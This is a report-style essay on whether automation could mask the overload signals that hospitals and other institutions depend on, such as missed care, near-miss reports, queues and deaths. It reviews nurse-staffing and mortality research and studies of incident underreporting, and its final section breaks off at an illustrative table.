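# Can automation hide the warning signals institutions rely on to detect overload?

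## How an institution notices that it is overloaded

The managers who could send more nurses to a short-staffed hospital ward work elsewhere in the building, so they mostly infer the shortage from warning signals, which are observable signs such as a queue, an error report or a complaint about workload. Public agencies with busy telephone lines also depend on these signals, as do AI developers whose staff have more work to check than they can read. Institutions of all three kinds now give AI some of the work that scarce staff used to do. This can relieve an overloaded institution, but it could also hide the signals without reducing the overload. Few researchers have tested directly whether this happens.

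*Understanding Socio-Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems* (Allen, Strange and colleagues, 2025) studied six hospital organisations in England and Wales between 2021 and 2023. Many senior nurses found out which wards were short-staffed by walking round them. One of them, when on call, set off at seven o'clock with pen and paper and finished, with luck, at half past nine. By then the count from the first ward was two and a half hours old. Only one of the six organisations had real-time workload data.

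All six used a formal tool that sorts patients on a five-point scale of need. These tools leave out the work of organising and coordinating care. Nurses take the readings at fixed times, so the tools also miss patients who come and go in between. *Patient-Count and Perceived Workload Associations With Missed Nursing Care* questions whether patient numbers and staffing ratios alone are enough to track workload.

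Managers in the six organisations relied on falls, pressure ulcers and medication errors to judge the quality of care. Staff log these on an incident-reporting platform, but a matron told the researchers that short-staffed nurses put patients before data entry. A senior nurse wondered whether a ward that reported no incidents was giving good care or had no time to fill in the form. So even without automation, a staff shortage can reduce the reporting that might reveal it.

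### Why trouble arrives suddenly

Demand is the work that arrives in a given time. Capacity is the amount of work of acceptable quality that an institution can do in that time. Slack is the capacity left after current demand is met. An institution is overloaded when demand exceeds capacity, or comes so close that staff delay work, do it less thoroughly or drop it.

The simplest model in queueing theory has one worker who takes cases in order, with cases arriving at random and needing random amounts of time. In the long run:

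average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

In a simple queueing model, the average time a case spends in the system, including both the wait and the work, is one divided by the spare capacity. Take a clerk who can finish an average of 10 cases an hour. If 8 cases arrive an hour, the average case spends 30 minutes in the system. At 9 an hour it spends 60 minutes, and at 9.5 it spends 120, so the last half-case adds twice as much time as the full case before it. At 10 there is no stable average, and the queue grows without limit. Someone tracking only how busy the clerk is would notice little of this, because she is busy 80% of the time at 8 cases an hour and 95% of the time at 9.5.

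The model also assumes that the clerk never changes how she works, but people do. Suppose that at 9.5 arrivals an hour she starts giving each case five minutes instead of six. She can now finish 12 an hour, and the average time in the system drops from 120 minutes to 24, which is shorter than before the rush began. The queue shortens by the same amount whether the minute she cut was padding or the time she used to check the file. Her capacity has risen only if it was padding, because capacity counts only work of acceptable quality.

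*Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) describes three buffers that help hospitals absorb a rush before patients suffer. Hospitals have spare beds, since planners usually aim for an average occupancy of 85% to 90%. Managers can arrange overtime, bring in temporary staff and cancel planned admissions at short notice. Doctors and nurses are also willing to work harder and longer. Staff treat the sickest patients first, which protects those patients for a while but leaves others worse off. Once these buffers run out, front-line staff cut corners even with seriously ill patients and make more mistakes under stress.

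To test this, they used the discharge records of 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions, such as stroke and pneumonia, in 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. Occupancy had no discernible effect on deaths until about 92.5% of a department's beds were full, after which deaths rose. About 17% of the patients were in a department above that threshold at some point in their first week, and among them high occupancy accounted for an estimated one death in seven.

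These are observational records, and crowding can change which patients are in the beds, because doctors may send healthier patients home early and leave a sicker group behind. The researchers adjusted for that. The exact figure of 92.5% remains contested. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* cites other work in which the best occupancy depends on the hospital's size and the specialty, and adds that a count of full beds doesn't measure how ill the patients are or how fast they turn over. The argument here depends more on the shape of the curve, which is flat for a long stretch and then steep, than on the exact figure.

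Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses *saturation* for the point at which a system has used up its ability to respond, and *brittleness* for the rapid collapse of performance when events push it past its limits. Woods also argues, from case studies, that people throughout an organisation stretch to fill the gaps, which makes it easy for others to miss how much spare capacity it needs, and they may then cut that capacity.

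### Five kinds of warning signal

| Signal | When it tends to appear | How it reaches a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Work left undone | Early | Somebody mentions it, or an auditor looks |
| Near-miss reports | Early | Somebody writes one |
| Complaints about workload | Early | Somebody speaks up |
| Queues | Early, if the work can wait | Often from automatic time records |
| Actual harm | Late | Death records; staff reports for most falls and drug errors |

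When nurses run out of time, they delay necessary care, leave it partly done or omit it, all of which count as missed care. The data in PSNet's *Missed Nursing Care* (2019), a guide from the US government's patient-safety site, come from asking nurses and patients. The guide cites a review of 42 studies in which between 55% and 98% of nurses reported missing at least one item, often on their last shift. Because some missed care is nearly always present, its presence is not much use as an alarm, and a manager has to watch for a change in the rate. *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* reaches much the same conclusion: reports of missed care cannot by themselves track whether a ward has enough nurses, though a change in their frequency could point to a problem. Omitting care under pressure can also become routine, and nurses who no longer find it unusual have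 no reason to report it.

NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England's health service, tries to use omissions in care as a same-day warning. Its "red flag" events include late pain relief, missed checks of vital signs, and a shortfall in registered-nurse time of eight hours or 25% of what the shift needs. Staff, patients or relatives report them to the nurse in charge. Of these examples, only the shortfall could be detected from a rota without anyone reporting it.

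A near miss is an error or hazard that could have caused harm but did not. Near-miss reports are in principle the ideal early warning, though a rise in reports can mean more danger or just more reporting. The warning can also arrive late. *Translating concerns into action* describes hospital wards where staff had grown so used to some recurring problems that they no longer reported them. The reports they did write could wait many weeks for review, and managers did little when no patient had been harmed. One service manager described visiting a ward, seeing people work very hard and sensing their frustration, but not finding out what it was about.

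Complaining about workload has a downside for the person who complains. Allen and colleagues heard plenty of disquiet on the wards, but their data contain no case of a nurse formally raising a concern. A divisional nurse described a call from ward staff who felt unsafe and wanted another nurse. She had none to send, so she offered to close the unit, which "always makes people really think how safe it is". That may be a fair way to identify urgent calls when there is nobody to send, but it also teaches staff not to call.

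A queue can reveal overload without anyone having the courage to report it, because a computer can log when each person arrived and when somebody saw them. But a queue forms only where work can wait. If staff are too busy to do a patient's two o'clock check, the check is missed and no queue forms. A queue can also build up far from its cause. According to the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, emergency departments in England gained staff without a proportionate improvement in performance, possibly because the wards beyond them were full. If so, a manager who blamed the queue on a shortage of emergency staff would have hired the wrong people.

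Harm to patients is the last signal to appear. It takes the form of falls, infections, drug errors, and deaths, including failure to rescue, which is the death of a patient after a complication. Deaths are indisputable, but the extra ones are hard to pick out. Kuntz and colleagues attributed 78 of the 4,247 deaths in their sample to high occupancy. Across 83 hospitals, that averages less than one death per hospital in one or two years of records, too few for any director to have found in the hospital's own figures.

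*Developing process safety indicators*, a guide from HSE, Britain's safety regulator for hazardous industries, advises managers to choose a small number of measures that give early warning when safety controls are deteriorating. Hospital staff seem more comfortable with signals that appear only after safety has failed. *Developing and testing a framework to measure and monitor safety in healthcare* reports that when researchers tried out a safety framework in three NHS organisations, staff at every level felt most comfortable answering whether care had been safe in the past.

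The right-hand column of the table matters most for the question of automation. Most early signals exist only because a person noticed something and passed it on.

### Three reasons a signal can fall

A warning signal may drop because the overload has eased. When a crowded hospital sends new patients to a neighbour, its occupancy falls, and the danger falls too because the neighbour has empty beds. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that this kind of pooling would have prevented 34% of the deaths they attributed to high occupancy.

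Displacement means that the overload has moved to a place where nobody measures it. British ambulances often queue outside emergency departments that have no room for the patients. In a survey of ambulance services, *How are handover delays from ambulances to emergency departments being addressed*, the remedies mentioned most often were grouping patients in corridors and handing them over quickly after a set time. The ambulance can then leave, which ends its delay, but the patient keeps waiting indoors. Nobody measured corridor care nationally in England until May 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Secretary sets plan for NHS to eradicate corridor care* (2026). By October, hospitals were recording a daily average of 2,718 episodes longer than 45 minutes in emergency departments alone. These facts suggest, but do not prove, that corridors took in part of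 the ambulance queue. Corridor care is not always the worse choice. HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in England's health service, describes such spaces as a difficult compromise in the interests of sharing risk. But failing to count corridor care is a fault even when using the corridor is justified.

When warning signals are hidden, the overload remains but people stop seeing it. *National survey evaluating the introduction of new and alternative staffing models*, which covers intensive care in the UK, found an increase in sites that did not formally monitor any adverse events in nursing care at senior level. The paper discusses this alongside research from the pandemic, when units consistently breached their nurse-to-patient ratios and nurses missed basic care. Executives at sites without this monitoring would have heard of fewer adverse events whether or not fewer occurred.

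To compare these cases, the rest of this report counts **a signal as hidden when it falls by a larger proportion than the risk it represents**. In an invented ward, for example, nurses miss 400 checks of vital signs a month and report 40 of them. A year later they report 20 a month. If they now miss only 200, the whole fall reflects relief. If an auditor finds that they still miss 360, the signal has fallen by half but the risk by only a tenth. The fall then reflects some relief but mostly hiding, because staff report one missed check in eighteen instead of one in ten.

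It is hard to tell whether automation has hidden an overload or cured it, because doing so requires a second measurement of the risk that doesn't depend on the same tired staff. That measurement must also cover the places where the risk could have moved, or a shift in risk will look like a reduction. Without it, a claim that automation has either hidden or cured an overload rests on analogy or inference.

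### Assistance and substitution

AI can assist nurses on a hospital ward while staffing stays the same, for example by drafting their notes or alerting them to a patient who is getting worse. It can also substitute for a nurse, as when software takes over a round of checks and the ward runs with one fewer nurse.

A shorter queue does not show whether software is doing its work well. If software takes over one of the six minutes that the clerk with 9.5 arrivals an hour spends on each case, the average time in the system falls from 120 minutes to 24, whether the software does that work well or badly. Other signals depend on people noticing and reporting problems. Substitution removes someone who might have done so, whereas assistance leaves her there and may even give her time to fill in the incident form that busy nurses skip. This is an inference from how the signals travel, and it could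 be wrong in a given workplace.

Software that assists staff this year can substitute for them the next, if a nurse resigns and her manager leaves the post empty because the ward seems to be coping. But some posts were already empty. Allen and colleagues cite a vacancy rate of 10.6% among registered nurses in England in June 2023, and temporary staff did not always fill the gaps. When AI covers a shift nobody would have worked, it doesn't remove anyone who could have noticed the overload. The fair comparison is therefore with the staff the ward would otherwise have had, which is often fewer than the rota shows.

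## From short staffing to missed care to deaths

Long before they had AI, hospitals filled gaps in nursing on their wards with nursing assistants, who need no formal training or professional registration. Researchers have compared this staffing with death records. Deaths are a measure of risk that doesn't depend on a tired nurse filling in a form, but a raw death rate reflects the surgeon's skill and the patient's health as well as the care on the ward.

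In 1992 Silber and colleagues proposed a way to separate some of these reasons. They studied about 6,000 people who had their gallbladder or prostate removed in American hospitals. According to *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient*, they linked deaths among patients with complications to the characteristics of the hospital and not to those of the patients. Whether a complication arose in the first place depended on the patients, as *Failure to rescue following anatomical lung resection* summarises the same work. Silber and colleagues coined the term *failure to rescue*, and the rate is a fraction:

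failure-to-rescue rate = deaths among patients with a complication / patients with a complication

If every death follows a complication, a hospital's overall death rate is its complication rate multiplied by its failure-to-rescue rate. Three invented hospitals show why the split is useful:

| Hospital | Operations | Patients with a complication | Deaths | Death rate | Failure to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
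| Northside | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Eastside | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2% | 20% |
| Westside | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 2% | 10% |

Eastside and Westside have the same death rate for different reasons. Westside's patients develop complications more often. Eastside's patients develop them no more often than Northside's, but are twice as likely to die once they do. A shortage of nurses who can spot and treat complications would tend to make a hospital look like Eastside.

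Researchers disagree about which complications to count. *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* cites a review that found 131 different complications in use across 295 studies. One US government version of the measure counts only six, including pneumonia, sepsis and shock, according to *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications, Failure-to-Rescue*. The rate can also change just because staff record complications differently. The lung-surgery researchers suspect that a patient's frailty affects rescue too, which would make the effects of patient and hospital harder to separate than Silber and colleagues suggested.

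The measure can still reveal trouble that overall mortality misses. *Impact of Residents' Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* looked at heart surgery after trainee doctors resigned and other medical staff took over their work. Deaths within 30 days did not increase, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the trainees' absence predicted more complications and more failures to rescue. The unadjusted rates showed no significant difference, so a manager looking only at the raw figures would have missed the problem.

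### The steps between a short shift and a death

In the usual account, a shortage of nurses leads to deaths by delaying treatment. With fewer nurses on the ward, they check each patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure less often, so nobody notices for a while that a patient is getting worse. The nurse who does notice is busy with someone else and calls the doctor late. Treatment then starts late, and the patient dies of an infection or a bleed that earlier treatment might have controlled.

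Researchers first linked short staffing to deaths. Aiken and colleagues (2002) compared 168 hospitals in Pennsylvania and found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds that a surgical patient would die within 30 days of admission, and 7% higher odds of failure to rescue. Aiken, Sloane and colleagues later found the same 7% increase in the odds of death in Europe (*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*). Neither comparison shows how short staffing might lead to deaths.

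In *Post-operative mortality, missed care and nurse staffing in nine countries*, Ball, Bruyneel and colleagues used the European data to test whether missed care was the step between short staffing and deaths. They had discharge records for 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or over in 300 hospitals, and a survey of 26,516 nurses in the same hospitals. The nurses reported which of 13 activities, such as pain management and giving drugs on time, they had left undone on their last shift for lack of time. On average, they had left 25.6% of the activities undone, and hospital averages ranged from 8.3% to 50%.

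The researchers tested for *mediation*, where one thing affects another through a third. If short staffing kills patients because nurses miss care, staffing should predict both missed care and deaths, and missed care should predict deaths. The link between staffing and deaths should also shrink when the analysis adjusts for missed care, because the adjustment removes the part of the link that runs through missed care. The table gives the odds ratios for death, where 1.068 means 6.8% higher odds.

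| What the model includes | One more patient per nurse | Ten points more missed care |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | 1.068 | – |
| Missed care | – | 1.159 |
| Both | 1.056 | 1.125 |

A 10-percentage-point increase in missed care was associated with 16% higher odds of death. Because only 1.3% of these patients died, that is roughly two more deaths per thousand patients. Adjusting for missed care reduced the odds ratio between staffing and death only from 1.068 to 1.056, or by about a sixth on the log-odds scale.

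A second analysis estimated the direct effect of staffing on deaths together with the effect through missed care. The effect through missed care was 0.005, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.010. The direct effect was no longer statistically significant, and Ball and colleagues concluded that missed care mediates the effect of staffing on deaths. But their best estimate of the direct effect was 0.013, more than twice as large. The result supports missed care as one way short staffing harms patients, though other ways could account for much of the harm.

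The test may also underestimate the role of missed care. It used a hospital-wide average of what nurses remembered leaving undone, and such imprecise measurement usually makes a middle step between staffing and deaths look weaker than it is. The patients had left hospital between 2007 and 2009, most of them before the 2009–2010 survey, so the nurses were not describing the care of the patients who died. At best, the survey captured how each hospital usually worked.

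Nurses' reports could reflect morale as much as missed care. Ball and colleagues reply that gloomy survey answers could not have produced the death figures, which came from hospital records. That is a good reply for the link between missed care and deaths, but it doesn't cover the link between staffing and missed care, because the same nurses reported both. The review *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* has the same weakness. In it, 14 of 18 studies linked low staffing to more missed care, but all 18 relied on surveys and none followed staffing and care over time.

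### Late checks and slow responses

One large hospital in the south of England had better records because nurses on its 32 general wards entered vital signs into an electronic system that logged the time of each set. In *Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals*, Griffiths, Ball and colleagues (2018) combined three years of these records with staff rotas and data on 138,133 admissions. Nurses and assistants missed 16% of the checks that were due. More registered-nurse time was associated with about 2% fewer missed checks among the sickest patients. Missed checks mediated part of the link between low nurse staffing and death, which strengthens the evidence for the European survey's conclusion.

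The researchers nonetheless advise against using the absolute rate of missed checks to decide how many nurses a ward needs. Short staffing may lead to deaths in several ways, and this rate reflects only one of them.

In *The association between nurse staffing levels and a failure to respond*, Smith, Redfern and colleagues (2020) used the same hospital's records to see what happened after an alarming reading. The hospital added up each patient's readings into an early warning score, with up to three points for each of six vital signs and two more if the patient was on oxygen. A patient who scored above 7 was supposed to see a doctor within 30 minutes. The records did not show doctors' visits, so the researchers counted a failure to respond if, within four hours, the score had not fallen below 7, the patient had not gone to intensive care and staff had not started end-of-life care.

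By this lenient standard, the response to scores above 7 succeeded only half the time. Each extra hour of registered nursing per patient per day was associated with about 2% fewer failures. Staffing made no detectable difference for a slightly lower score and a limit of 16 hours. The measure is crude because it counts a case as a failure even if a doctor treated the patient at once but the patient stayed very ill. The data also don't record when a nurse realised that a patient was in danger, so that step in the chain is inferred from the steps before and after it.

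### Nursing assistants in place of nurses

The closest precedent for replacing nurses with machines comes from the same hospital. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues, 2018) examined whether assistants could make up for missing registered nurses. The average ward provided 4.75 hours of registered nursing and 2.99 hours of assistants' time per patient per day. The study compared each ward with its own average, so that a ward that needed more nurses because its patients were unusually sick did not count as well staffed just for having them.

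Each day that a patient spent on a ward with fewer nurses than usual raised the hazard of death, roughly the risk of dying at any given moment, by 3%. A day with fewer assistants than usual raised it by 4%, but the benefit of assistants stopped at about the usual level. Each extra hour of registered nursing lowered the hazard by 3%, while extra hours from assistants brought no detectable gain. A fitted curve showed higher risk with either too few assistants or too many. The researchers found no sign that a shortage of nurses did less harm on days with plenty of assistants.

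Wards may have called in extra assistants because their patients needed more help. Griffiths and colleagues think this unlikely, because assistant staffing was unrelated to their measures of patients' risk. But those measures came from diagnoses and the first set of vital signs, so they would not show that a patient became confused on the third night and needed someone to sit with him. Griffiths and colleagues suggest instead that adding assistants divides the work in a way that keeps registered nurses away from the bedside, so nurses have fewer chances to notice a change between scheduled checks.

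At this hospital, the overall rate of missed checks depended on the combined hours of nurses and assistants, and the mix of the two made no difference. But failures to respond to the sickest patients fell with more nurses' hours and not detectably with more assistants' hours. A manager who judged staffing by completed checks might have thought an assistant as good as a nurse. The evidence for this contrast is limited, because the estimated reduction in failures was 2% for nurses and 1% for assistants, with overlapping margins of error. The three findings also come from the same hospital, so they are not independent.

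Later studies agree that registered nurse staffing affects patient deaths, but they disagree about assistants. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues, 2025) covered 626,313 admissions at four English NHS trusts, which run public hospitals. It found that each day short of registered nurses raised the hazard of death by 8%, and each day short of support staff by 7%. *Team composition and productivity* (Kelly, Propper and Zaranko, 2022) covered 52 wards at another trust and found that one more registered nurse cut the odds of a death by about 10%, while one more assistant made no difference. None of these studies shows that a ward can replace nurses with assistants without making patients less safe.

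Qualifications do not explain all of this. Saville and colleagues estimate that covering shortages with agency staff would save 62% fewer lives than covering them with permanent staff. Kelly and colleagues found that when a trust's registered nurses had worked there a year longer on average, the odds of a death were 7.2% lower. A nurse who knows the hospital seems to do something useful that an equally qualified nurse who is new to it does less well.

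None of these studies tested a machine, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy works best for routine checks. A nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure can also see that he is pale, breathless or not making sense. If an assistant or a sensor takes it, the reading still reaches the chart, but the nurse has one less reason to visit the bed. If this is why extra assistants did not help, sensors could fail to help for the same reason.

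A machine differs from an assistant in other ways. Smith and colleagues explain their result by saying that assistants are unlikely to have the training to interpret abnormal readings and act on them without a nurse. Software can supply part of what the assistants lacked by computing the warning score and paging a doctor. It can also keep checking through the night, but it can't turn a patient in bed, and a doctor still has to come. So we can't conclude from the assistant studies that machines will fail, but the studies do suggest that hospitals should judge a substitute by what happens to patients after the reading, because the response can be slow even when the readings are complete.

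### Deaths rose but reported falls did not

Allen and colleagues found that managers use falls, among other events, to judge the quality of nursing. A later version of the research by Kelly and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, compared falls with deaths on the same wards. *Nurse Shortages Linked to Higher Mortality in English Hospital* summarises its results from 18,922 ward-days (one ward on one day). When a ward was short of registered nurses, the odds of a death rose and more patients went to intensive care, but the shortages had no detectable effect on reported falls.

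A manager who watched only the falls figures would have had no warning of the extra deaths. The figures may have been accurate but measured a different risk. The effect on deaths was largest among patients with sepsis, a dangerous response to infection in which early treatment is critical, and a ward can be slow to recognise sepsis without more patients falling. It's also possible that falls increased but busy staff reported fewer of them, or that the increase was too small to detect. The summary doesn't include enough information to choose between these explanations.

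Other evidence does link falls to staffing. *Consequences, costs and cost-effectiveness of workforce configurations in English acute hospitals* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2025) used the four trusts' data and found that each extra hour of registered nursing per patient per day was associated with about 6% fewer reported falls and 15% fewer falls causing severe harm. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* cites research that strongly associates higher staffing with fewer falls. So reported falls sometimes reflect staffing levels, but a manager can't count on them to show a shortage.

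Unlike falls, the other incidents reported at the four trusts rose with registered nurse staffing. Across 128,620 reports, each extra hour of registered nursing was associated with 4% more reports overall, including 4% more of drug errors and 6% more of tissue damage, the category that covers pressure ulcers. Taken at face value, this would mean that extra nursing harms patients.

The patients' medical records suggest otherwise. Among surgical patients at the same trusts, those who had too few registered nurses on all of their first five days had 85% higher odds of a pressure ulcer than those who had enough on all five. Griffiths and colleagues think that better-staffed wards find and report more of the incidents that occur. The drug error reports fit this explanation, because a nurse short of time is more likely to skip the form for a late tablet than for an overdose. Extra nursing time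 was associated with more reports of minor errors, but the increase was smaller for errors that did more harm. For severe harm the estimate was a decrease, though there were too few cases to be sure.

If that is right, short-staffed wards file fewer incident reports even as the risk to patients rises. But the two sources do not cover the same patients. The wards with the most nurses per patient may also have the frailest patients, and adjusting for average risk may not remove that difference. The increase in reports also shrank less consistently with severity for tissue damage than for drug errors. These findings are good evidence that an incident count can mislead, but weaker evidence of how many incidents go unreported.

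### Does short staffing cause the deaths?

None of these studies randomly assigned patients to short-staffed wards. In its 2014 guidance on safe staffing, NICE judged the evidence on staffing, ward-level factors and outcomes insufficient. Most of the research available at the time compared hospitals with one another, and hospitals with more nurses may also have more of other resources.

Griffiths and colleagues found support for that objection when they compared 138 English trusts. Trusts with more patients per registered nurse had higher mortality, but the association was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for numbers of doctors and other health professionals, such as therapists. Ball and colleagues had adjusted for hospital size, teaching status and technology, but not for the number of doctors. Their 7% figure may therefore partly reflect a lack of doctors.

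Comparing a ward with itself on different days avoids much of this problem, because a ward's equipment and wealth hardly change from day to day. These comparisons still find more deaths after short-staffed days. Doctors could be scarce on the same days as nurses, such as weekends, but adjusting for weekends and the time of year did not change the estimates for the four trusts.

Kelly and colleagues point out that the hospital drew up rotas about three months ahead, before anyone knew who would be in the beds, so sicker patients are unlikely to have changed the planned staffing. They also looked at short-term sickness among the most senior nurses, which has no obvious connection with how ill the patients are. When one of these nurses was off sick, the odds of a death rose by 63%. The later version of the research found that gaps in staffing were unrelated to the deaths predicted from the patients'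 condition, and that deaths on one day did not meaningfully change staffing on the next. Together, these checks make a causal explanation much more plausible than the older hospital comparisons could.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the four trusts, the researchers counted a day as short-staffed if staffing was below the ward's own average, as it was on 45% of days. If shortages cause deaths, severe shortages should cause more, but the estimate hardly changed when the researchers counted only days well below the average, and the total number of missing hours predicted deaths only weakly. This may be partly because a stricter definition of "short" moves the mildly short days into the comparison group, which narrows the contrast. Griffiths and colleagues calculate that ending all these shortages could have prevented 6,527 of 31,885 deaths, but only if the association is entirely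 causal and the added staff would have had the estimated effect.

Studies of this kind can also miss a permanent shortage. AJMC's *Nurse Understaffing Linked to Higher Mortality, Readmissions* (2026) reports on research by Morioka and colleagues into 77,289 admissions at nine Japanese hospitals. In-hospital mortality was 3.3% among patients who experienced understaffing and 2.5% among the rest, and the gap was about the same after similar patients were matched. Understaffing in the evening and at night made no significant difference. The researchers defined understaffing by each ward's own median, which AJMC notes may treat low staffing as normal. A ward that is short of nurses all year would still have many days that count as adequately staffed. In the four English trusts, raising the threshold to 110% of a ward's usual nursing hours increased the estimated effect of a short day from 8%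 to 12%, which suggests that the usual level was itself too low.

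## What near-miss reports and workload complaints can tell managers

Comparing a ward's good and bad days can miss a shortage that lasts all year, but the nurses who work there know about it. They can tell managers by reporting near misses and complaining about their workload. Both signals were already weak in hospitals without AI, so a low number of reports after a hospital installs software doesn't show that the software hid anything.

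### From the error to the manager's desk

Suppose a doctor prescribes a child ten times the intended dose of a drug, and the nurse about to give it sees that the dose looks wrong. She phones the doctor, he corrects it, and the child is unharmed. For a manager to learn from this near miss, the nurse must notice the error, think it worth reporting, find the time and file a form. Somebody else must then classify, read and act on the report.

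Two teams of Australian researchers searched patients' records for prescribing errors, then checked whether staff had spotted each error and whether it had a matching incident report. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) covered two teaching hospitals in Sydney, and *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) covered two children's hospitals. The table shows the errors that each team thought could seriously affect a patient.

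| Hospitals | Serious errors found at audit | Noticed by staff | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teaching hospitals in Sydney | 539 | 118 | 7 |
| Two children's hospitals | 2,224 | 580 | 25 |

Staff noticed about a quarter of these errors and reported about one in twenty of those they noticed. Some of the errors reached the patient, so not all were near misses. The Sydney team relied on evidence in the records, so it could have overlooked an error that a nurse caught with a quick phone call.

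Both teams also watched nurses giving drugs. At the Sydney hospitals, 27% of 7,451 administrations contained at least one error. At the children's hospitals, the observers saw 2,883 errors, 144 of them associated with actual harm. Nobody filed an incident report about any of the errors observed in either study. A nurse who gives a drug wrongly usually doesn't know it, so someone else has to catch the mistake, which can take a long time. Amy Edmondson's 1996 paper on drug errors, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, opens with a heart patient who had been put on a bag of lidocaine instead of heparin. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient before an evening nurse noticed.

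The nurse who caught the tenfold dose has already solved the problem, so she may think there is nothing to report. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies and found that some nurses did not count near misses as errors, or saw them as routine. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Literature review* describes a survey in which all the nurses said they always reported a drug error if the patient needed treatment to correct it, but fewer than 20% of the doctors or nurses said they reported near misses.

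A nurse who thinks an incident is worth reporting also needs time to report it. In *Patient Safety Culture*, a study of hospital nurses, 82% said they had reported no incident in the past year, and some blamed a long and complicated form. Short staffing suppresses reports by leaving nurses less time to file them, as a matron in the study by Allen and colleagues described.

Fear also stops people from filing reports. Nurses in the studies that Smit and Peddle reviewed worried about discipline, their jobs and what colleagues would think. But fear may not be the main obstacle everywhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at a large Chinese hospital. About 70% had seen a near miss in the past year, and 31% of those nurses had formally reported one. A nurse who saw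 ten and reported one counted as having reported, so the share of near misses that reached the system could be lower still.

The nurses' opinion of the reporting system, including how easy it was to use, predicted reporting better than anything else the researchers measured. Reporting may partly have shaped that opinion, since people who have filed a report know where to find the form. The general safety climate did not predict reporting once the researchers adjusted for the reporting system and for barriers such as fear of blame. But a good climate may increase reporting by lowering those barriers, in which case the adjustment would remove its effect.

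After the form is submitted, someone has to categorize the event. The tenfold dose would probably go under prescribing errors. If the doctor wrote it while covering two people's work, a manager looking for signs of short staffing might never see it. Hospitals also differ in what they count. The inspector general of the US health department found in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* that hospitals often left events out because they defined harm narrowly.

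The inspector general's staff reviewed the records of patients discharged in October 2018 to identify harm, then asked the hospitals about 266 of the events they found. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and it was unclear whether those systems had captured another 16%. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

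Hospitals had captured the remaining 94 events, mostly through reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring of patients. The inspector general had enough information to see what happened next for 48 of them. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to a change such as staff training. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, which studied patients discharged ten years earlier, found that only 14% of harm was captured. That figure covered incident reporting alone, so the higher later figure doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report.

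As a rough estimate from these figures, staff at the Australian children's hospitals would notice about 260 of every 1,000 serious prescribing errors and report 11. If the hospitals investigated those reports as often as the American hospitals investigated reported harm, they would look into four. They would probably investigate near misses less often, because nobody was hurt.

### Problems that nurses fix themselves

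Nurses also keep many smaller failures to themselves. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine American hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses met 194 failures, or about four every five hours. Of these, 28 were errors and 166 were problems, meaning that something a nurse needed was missing, wrong or late, or that something got in the nurse's way.

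For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what she needed to continue caring for the patient, without looking for the cause or telling anyone who could remove it. A night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, along with several spare sets for her colleagues, which left the other unit short. Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) describes nurses who repeatedly searched the nursery for security tags that had slipped off babies' ankles.

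The researchers counted a nurse as doing more even if she only told someone about the problem, and nurses did so only 7% of the time. In one case, an intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping child to the cancer ward without taking him off his specialised bed. Besides sending the bed back, the cancer nurse rang the other unit's manager to explain what had gone wrong, and began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

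Tucker and Edmondson do not think the nurses were lazy. Nine of the ten nurses they watched for a full shift stayed an average of 45 minutes late, without pay, to finish their work. Coping with failures took about 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift, but the extra time didn't appear on any rota. Seven in ten nurses they interviewed believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone, and asking for help could look like incompetence. Most also found getting round obstacles satisfying. Others had tried to change things and given up, as one nurse explained: "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

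Nurses cannot reasonably be expected to report every one of these problems. At the rate the researchers observed, a nurse who spent ten minutes writing up each failure would lose more than an hour of every shift. Fetching the linen was also the right thing to do for the patient. But when nurses handle everything this way, a manager sees patients in clean beds and has no reason to ask how the linen got there. Tucker and Edmondson conclude that when managers hear nothing about failures, the more likely explanation is that the managers are not around or not receptive. The researchers noticed that managers learned of more problems when they were on the unit.

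The study is small, and a third of the observation took place in one hospital's intensive-care unit. But the pattern varied only modestly between hospitals, and most of the sample had a good reputation for nursing, so a few bad wards are unlikely to explain the result.

### The same count can mean different things

A manager who counts reports is looking at two quantities multiplied together:

number of reports = number of events × share of events that staff report

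The manager knows the number of reports but neither of the other two. Here are three invented months that produce the same count:

| Month | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month, open ward | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Dangerous month, fearful ward | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Open ward after two nurses leave | 40 | 50% | 20 |

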